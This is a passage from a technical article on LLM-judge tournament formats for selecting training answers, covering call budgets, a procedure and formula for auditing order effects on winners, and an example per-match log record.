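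Another version showed the judge all the candidates in a single prompt, which removed the need for matches. It stopped at 20 million steps because it wrongly classified an agent as having solved the game.

### Comparing formats without training

Guan and Du select answers without training on them, which avoids many of these complications. They chose a single-elimination bracket because it needs the fewest matches, and compared it with double elimination and a Swiss format. The judge compares each pair of answers on five aspects in both display orders, so each match takes ten calls. A bracket of eight answers uses 70 calls per problem, while a round-robin would use 280.

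Comparing a bracket with a round-robin therefore mixes the effect of the format with that of the number of judgments. A fairer test would give every format the same candidates and the same number of calls. With 28 calls per prompt, for example, a developer could run one round-robin, four shuffled ladders, two double eliminations or a bracket with four calls per match. To learn whether the format affects training, the developer would need to train several models with each one, since a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

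### An audit for order effects

A developer can measure how much order affects an existing pipeline without training anything:

1. Draw a random sample of about 500 prompts and save all the candidates, so that every run compares the same texts.
2. Run the selection several times in the original order. Any changes of winner come from randomness in the judge or the tie rule.
3. Run it under at least five random orders, leaving the judge, its instructions and the tie rule unchanged.
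4. For both sets of runs, calculate how often two runs on the same prompt pick different winners.

If candidate c wins w(c) of the R runs on a prompt, the share of pairs of runs with different winners is

```
1 − [sum over c of  w(c) × (w(c) − 1)] / [R × (R − 1)]
```

Averaging this over the prompts gives the rate at which the winner changes. In the four-candidate example, two shuffled ladders would pick different winners 69% of the time, and two shuffled brackets 44%. If a pipeline's winner changed on 20% of prompts under different orders and on 12% under the same order, order would account for roughly eight percentage points. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on the 20% is at most about four points.

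With eight candidates, a more thorough option is to collect verdicts on all 28 pairs in both display orders, which takes 56 calls per prompt, and have a computer replay all 40,320 entry orders. Because the stored verdicts cover both display orders, the replay can reproduce a ladder that always shows the incumbent first. It can also test other tie rules and formats without further calls. However, the replay treats every verdict as fixed, including those that arose by chance, so the developer should repeat some calls to see how often the verdicts change.

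If the winner often changes when the candidates are shuffled, the cause may be only noise. The developer can look for bias by comparing the winners from the original order with those from the shuffled orders. If one model supplies 60% of the winners in the original order and 50% after shuffling, the original order favours that model. The same comparison works for length, style and the number of revisions. When the winner changes, people or a different judge can compare the old and new winners, without knowing which is which, to see whether quality has changed too.

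For ongoing checks, the pipeline should save a record of every match. In a ladder, one record might look like this:

```
prompt:           1042
judge version:    judge-3
shuffle seed:     77120
entry order:      c4, c1, c7, c2, c8, c3, c6, c5
match:            2 of 7
incumbent:        c1
challenger:       c7
first call:       c1 in first slot, verdict c1
second call:      c7 in first slot, verdict c7
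tie:              yes, contradictory verdicts
tie settled by:   coin flip
advances:         c7
```

A separate list should give the model, settings and length of each candidate. The entry order shows whether certain kinds of output tend to enter late, and the display slots show any slot bias. The developer can use the tie fields to count how many final winners needed a coin flip to advance, then drop the training examples that depend on those flips or run more comparisons on those prompts.
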